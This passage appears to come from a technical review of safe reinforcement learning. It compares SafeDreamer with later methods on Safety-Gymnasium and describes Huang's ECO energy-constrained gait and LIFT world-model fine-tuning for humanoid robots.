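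SafeDreamer did much worse in tests with sensor input. Latyshev and colleagues compared it with their own method, SPOWL, which also combines planning with a safe policy. SPOWL searches for plans that are at least as rewarding and as safe as what its policy would do, rather than using a fixed cost limit in planning. If it estimates that a plan is unreliable, it follows the policy. The table shows average reward and cost after five million training steps.

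| Task | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 | 0 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| PointButton1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 | 0 | 31.3 | 1.0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 | 0 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 | 0 | 38.9 | 2.0 |

SafeDreamer did not learn the tasks for the four-legged Doggo and Ant, so its zeros there are not a success. It failed on Ant because it needs runs longer than 16 steps to collect data, and the Ant task can end sooner. The low scores on the other tasks are harder to explain. In 2024, Huang's team had modified the sensor input to make it easier for the model to learn, and a different input may account for part of the gap.

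SafeDreamer did better with images. *FOSP* (2024) tested an idea close to Huang's proposal, training on recorded data first and then fine-tuning through interaction. Across five tasks, the FOSP method averaged a reward of 16.6 and a cost of 0.54. SafeDreamer trained in the same two stages averaged 12.5 and 1.01, and its planning version, trained only through interaction, averaged 12.9 and 1.77. FOSP also ran on a real robot arm with unfamiliar obstacles. After fine-tuning, the arm still collided in 20 to 30% of tests, far from the near-zero costs in simulation.

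As and colleagues got results that contradict the 2024 ranking. In their image tests on the older Safety Gym, BSRP-Lag generally did worse than both ActSafe and LAMBDA on reward and safety. As also led the work on LAMBDA, so each team found that its own method did better. The set-ups also differed, because Huang's team gave all agents a rear view as well as a forward one and used the stricter cost limit. The claim that SafeDreamer beats LAMBDA is therefore reliable only for conditions like those in the original paper.

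*RECREG* (2026) used the combination behind BSRP-Lag as a baseline, pairing DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian in PointGoal1, but did not use SafeDreamer itself. The baseline earned a reward of 19.1 with a violation rate of 1.1%, while DreamerV3 alone earned 22.2 with a violation rate of 5.6%. Two shielding methods, which step in when an action looks too risky, had violation rates of 0.5% or less but earned rewards of only about 17. The paper suggests that the Lagrangian version had more violations because its penalty kept fluctuating.

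Some newer work also replaces the hand-written cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model that predicts video to train robot policies that follow written instructions, and it learns from data what counts as unsafe. SafeDreamer also learned to predict costs, but it relied on the simulator to label every unsafe step.

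## How has he applied reinforcement learning to humanoid robots?

At BIGAI, Huang has moved from simulated wheeled robots to walking humanoids. ECO limits the energy a robot uses to walk, with the same kind of constraint that his earlier work used to limit collisions. LIFT uses a world model so a robot can keep learning in new conditions with less risk of falling.

### Why trial and error is risky on a humanoid

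A robot standing still stays upright only if its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area of floor enclosed by the parts of its feet that touch the ground. A humanoid in mid-step has only one sole on the ground, so its support polygon is usually smaller than a four-legged robot's, and a small error can topple it.

Such errors are a deliberate part of reinforcement learning, because a policy in training varies its actions at random to find better ones. *HumanoidNDM* (2026), a paper on adapting humanoids to new conditions, measured the effect on a real Unitree G1 robot raising its arms. Adding random noise to the robot's actions made its joints jitter about 17 times as much and its body rock about 16 times as much. In the LIFT paper, Huang and colleagues warn that this kind of noise may cause falls and damage the motors.

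Both of Huang's papers avoid random exploration on the real robot. ECO learns entirely in simulation. LIFT learns both in simulation and from a real robot, but it tries random actions only in its world model.

### ECO: energy as a constraint

Huang is the first of nine authors on the ECO paper. All but Yaodong Yang are at BIGAI, some as interns or students from other universities.

Designers usually discourage wasteful walking by subtracting an energy penalty from the reward. ECO makes energy use a cost with its own limit *b*:

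$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\tau_{t}^{j}\,\dot q_{t}^{j}\right|\right]\le b.$$

For each joint *j*, τ is the motor's torque and $\dot q$ is the joint's turning speed. Their product is mechanical power, so a joint turning at 2 radians per second with a torque of 0.5 newton metres contributes 1 watt. For walking at 0.1 metres per second, the limit was 60 joules over a 24-second run, or 2.5 watts on average. The formula discounts later energy use, whereas the 60 joules is an undiscounted total, and the paper does not explain the conversion between them.

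A second constraint keeps the gait symmetrical. If the policy lifts the left leg in some situation, it should lift the right leg in the mirrored situation. The constraint limits the squared difference between the two actions after mirroring one of them. Without it, the robot walked unnaturally.

The team limited energy use with the same mathematics as for collisions, a CMDP with a multiplier for each constraint. A collision limit can be zero, but a walking robot has to use some energy, so the team had to find out how low the limit could go. An average limit also suits energy better than collisions, because a battery has to supply only the total, so a run that uses little energy can make up for one that uses a lot.

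To set ECO's energy limit, Huang and colleagues started from ordinary PPO, which learned to walk using about 100 joules per run. They then tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60 as the best trade-off between energy use and stability. The search took about four hours. ECO therefore still needs some tuning, but the limit being tuned has a physical meaning. They also tried nine weights for an energy penalty in PPO's reward, and none gave a satisfactory balance.

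ECO removes one difficult trade-off from the reward, but the reward still contains 12 other terms with hand-set weights, for aims such as matching the commanded speed and lifting the feet high enough.

### Which constrained algorithm worked best

The team trained policies for BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall that weighs 4.8 kilograms. They ran 8,192 simulated copies in parallel and varied friction, payload and motor strength, so that the policy would not depend on one exact set of conditions. They compared PPO-Lagrangian, the version ECO uses, with three other ways of enforcing the constraints:

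- CRPO maximises reward while the policy is within its limits and switches to reducing cost when it isn't. It could meet the limits, but training was unstable.
- IPO adds a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. With a low penalty weight it exceeded the energy limit. With a weight ten times higher it kept to the limit, but runs ended earlier.
- P3O adds a penalty proportional to the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. It met both limits but took longer to train.

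PPO-Lagrangian settled at about 60 joules, and its runs lasted close to the full 24 seconds. It did much better here than on the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. One plausible reason is that every step of walking uses energy, so the algorithm gets constant feedback on what it has to limit, while collisions happen only occasionally.

### ECO's results on BRUCE

The other main baseline was model predictive control (MPC), which plans the robot's next movements from a simplified physical model instead of learning a policy. The table gives average motor power at a target speed of 0.1 metres per second in Gazebo, a simulator not used for training, and at similar speeds on the real robot.

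| Method | Power in Gazebo (W) | Speed of real robot (m/s) | Power on real robot (W) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MPC | 9.27 | 0.124 | 9.12 |
| PPO | 3.15 | 0.126 | 3.91 |
| ECO | 2.37 | 0.122 | 1.75 |

On the real robot, ECO used less than half as much motor power as PPO and about a fifth as much as MPC. Huang and colleagues put the ratio of MPC to ECO at roughly six to one, based on a graph of cumulative energy, but the averages in the table give 5.2. Each average covers ten runs of ten seconds. The team chose sets of runs with similar speeds from a larger number of experiments, which makes the comparison fairer, but the choice of runs could still have biased the results.

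These figures include only mechanical motor power. A motor draws current to hold a knee bent, but the formula gives zero power because the joint isn't turning. The figures also exclude heat losses and the power used by computers, so battery life would probably improve by a smaller factor.

ECO also kept to its energy limit less reliably outside the training simulator. At a target speed of 0.2 metres per second, the limit was 3.3 watts. ECO averaged 2.85 watts in the training simulator and 3.51 in Gazebo, another simulator, slightly over the limit but still well below PPO's 5.18 watts.

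In simulated pushes from eight directions, BRUCE withstood more force with ECO than with MPC and about as much as with PPO, so saving energy did not make it easier to knock over. The real robot also recovered from pushes and walked outdoors. With ECO, it kept its knees straighter, stepped more lightly and bobbed up and down less than with the baselines, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

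ECO did worse when the team added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, for a total of five constraints. Runs became much shorter, and none of the three algorithms tested in this setting met the self-collision limit. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy's cost estimates lacked the right information, since it is hard to tell from joint angles alone whether two limbs will touch. They also think that a humanoid has fewer ways to move without falling than a four-legged robot, so each extra constraint leaves it fewer options. The final version of ECO went back to two constraints and left self-collision, the constraint closest to ordinary physical safety, as a penalty in the reward.

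Stairs are another problem because a robot saves energy on flat ground by keeping its feet low, but has to lift them higher to climb. The team proposes relaxing the energy limit when stairs are expected.

### LIFT's first stage: training in simulation

ECO finishes training its policy before deploying it on the robot, so the policy may perform worse if the floor or the task changes. Huang is the first of six authors on LIFT, a method for continuing training with little new data.

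It starts with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. SAC stores past experience and reuses it, unlike PPO. For each situation, the policy gives an average action and a spread around it, and training adjusts both to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{i=1,2}Q_i(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

*Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are two critics' estimates of the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*. SAC uses the lower one to guard against overestimation. The second term is larger for less likely actions, so it favours variety, and α sets how much weight variety gets.

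Huang and colleagues trained a policy for the 12 leg joints of a Booster T1 humanoid in about 1,000 parallel simulations. Training took about half an hour on one graphics card, down from seven hours before they tuned the settings. The tuning took about ten hours.

Across six tasks with the T1 and the Unitree G1, this stage earned at least as much reward as PPO and FastTD3, a fast algorithm that also reuses experience. It reached its best level sooner on rough ground and at about the same time on flat ground. The T1 policy worked on the real robot without further training, including on grass, mud and slopes. PPO can also produce policies that transfer directly, so the main reason to use SAC is what it allows later.

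### The second stage: a world model with built-in physics

SafeDreamer's world model had to learn everything about motion from data. LIFT's starts with the standard equation for a body made of rigid, jointed parts:

$$M(q)\,\ddot q+C(q,\dot q)+G(q)=B\tau+J^{\top}F^{e}+\tau^{d}.$$

Here *q* is the position of the body and joints, $\dot q$ their velocity and $\ddot q$ their acceleration. *M* describes the robot's mass and how it is distributed, *C* describes how the moving limbs affect one another, and *G* represents gravity. *B* maps the motor torques τ onto the joints. The designers know *M*, *C*, *G* and *B* from the robot's shape and weight, and they can calculate τ from the policy's action.

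The unknown terms are $J^{\top}F^{e}$, the effect of contact forces such as the floor pushing on a foot, and τ<sup>d</sup>, losses such as friction. A neural network estimates their sum, τ<sub>φ</sub>, from the state and action. The model can then solve for acceleration,

$$\ddot q=M(q)^{-1}\left[B\tau+\tau_\phi(s,a)-C(q,\dot q)-G(q)\right],$$

and work out the next position and velocity in small time steps. The network also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It learns from data saved during the first stage, by comparing predicted states with what happened next.

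The idea comes from SSRL, a 2024 method that taught a four-legged robot to walk with three minutes of real-world data. To make it work on humanoids, the team had to add body height to the model's input, because predictions became unstable without it.

### The third stage: exploring only in the model

LIFT then repeats a cycle in the new environment:

1. The robot acts for up to 1,000 steps, always taking the policy's average action.
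2. The new data updates the world model.
3. Starting from recorded states, the policy tries random variations in the model for up to 20 steps. An imagined run stops if the robot tilts too far, moves too fast or drops too low.
4. SAC updates the policy with the real and imagined experience, and the robot tries the new version.

Suppose the policy's average action moves a knee by 0.30 radians, with a spread of 0.05. The real robot always uses 0.30, while imagined robots might try 0.24 or 0.37. If 0.37 works better in the model, the average shifts towards it, and the real robot tries a larger movement only after that shift.

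### Tests in a second simulator

Most of the evidence for fine-tuning comes from moving policies between two simulators, MuJoCo Playground and Brax, which calculate contact with the ground differently. In the first stage, the team trained the T1 at target speeds from 1 metre per second backwards to 1 metre per second forwards. In Brax, the team raised the maximum target speed to 1.5 metres per second.

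The T1 was unstable at 1.5 metres per second before fine-tuning and walked steadily at about that speed afterwards. Fine-tuning took 40,000 steps, or 800 seconds of robot time. LIFT also succeeded at the lower target speeds, with results averaged over eight training runs. The G1 also nearly reached 1.5 metres per second.

The alternatives to LIFT all failed. PPO began reasonably but got worse and eventually collapsed, FastTD3 swung widely before collapsing, and SAC without a world model quickly diverged. But the test allowed only average actions in the new environment, and these algorithms normally rely on random ones. The result shows that they perform badly under LIFT's restriction, not that they can't fine-tune a humanoid at all.

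Training from scratch didn't work either. In a preliminary test using an SSRL-style world model with either SAC or PPO, no version got the T1 to walk at even 0.2 metres per second within 48 hours on a single simulation. In the main experiments, removing both pretraining stages left the robot mostly standing still. Removing only the world model's pretraining slowed learning but did not prevent it.

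Fine-tuning failed completely when the team replaced LIFT's built-in physics with a set of five ordinary neural networks trained on the same data. Random actions led these networks to predict impossible body heights, which ruined the critics' estimates. The team kept LIFT's other settings for this test, so the networks might have done better with their own tuning.

### The test on a real Booster T1

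For the real-robot test, Huang and colleagues deliberately started with a weak policy. They trained it on flat ground and removed most of the energy-related penalties, leaving only one for abrupt changes in action. The policy worked in both simulators but failed on the robot. This fits ECO's finding that a robot can save energy and walk steadily at the same time, although the test didn't isolate the effect of energy.

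After 80 to 590 seconds of real data, the robot stood more upright, stepped more smoothly and held a steadier speed. Reward rose in all three training runs. These results are good evidence that LIFT can repair a poor policy with a few minutes of data, but weaker evidence that it can improve a policy that already walks well. The team did not test PPO or FastTD3 in the same way on the robot.

Those few minutes of data also took hours to collect and use. The robot walked for up to eight seconds at a time, then waited while the computer updated the world model and policy, and the team often had to change the robot's battery. The robot could not measure its own height, so it had to stay within view of a motion-capture system, external cameras that track its position. Its speed estimates also drifted, which makes the measured improvement in speed less certain. The team expects to fix these problems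 by using onboard cameras and collecting data while training continues.

### "Safe" without a cost limit

Huang and colleagues say that LIFT makes fine-tuning safer. They reduce the risk of data collection by removing random actions from the real robot. This is not safety in the CMDP sense, because LIFT's policy maximises reward without a separate cost, a cost limit or a multiplier.

The average action can still be bad, especially when the policy is in unfamiliar surroundings. On the real T1, software ended a run if the robot exceeded set limits on its movement, and human operators stopped it when they saw unsafe behaviour, such as drifting towards an obstacle. The robot then switched to a mode that damps its movements. These precautions are sensible, but the paper doesn't report how many falls or emergency stops occurred, so a designer can't use it to estimate how many falls to expect.

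ECO sets two explicit constraints, the main one on energy, but it never learns on the robot. Neither paper combines ECO's constraints with LIFT's world model and learning on a robot in the way SafeDreamer had proposed.

### Later work on the same problem

*HumanoidNDM*, from October 2026, groups LIFT with methods that explore passively. It accepts that these methods are practical on real robots but argues that they cover too narrow a range of states and actions. Its method makes slow, smooth changes to the movement the robot is trying to copy. On the G1, this raised joint jitter only from 0.076 to 0.099, compared with 1.275 for random action noise. The robot then adapted to weights, elastic bands and a damaged motor using 50 to 200 recorded attempts per task, without motion capture.

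The criticism is reasonable, because a world model's accuracy is limited by its training data, and LIFT's real data all comes from average actions. But *HumanoidNDM* did not test LIFT, and LIFT's built-in physics is meant to help when data is limited in this way. The newer method assumes that the robot stays in contact with the ground. This lets it estimate height without external cameras, but the assumption would not hold for a jump.

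The evidence is stronger for LIFT's use of known physics. *DynaMimic* (Xing, Linyi Huang and colleagues, 2026) also combined known equations of motion with learned contact forces. Its model predicts the force on each of 15 body parts separately, whereas LIFT's estimates one combined effect. On a set of 60 recorded human movements, its errors in joint position were 18.6% lower than those of a similar method that learned the physics implicitly. The resulting policies let a real humanoid do a cartwheel and vault over a box. They learned in simulation, though, so this supports LIFT's kind of world model more than its way of learning on a real robot.
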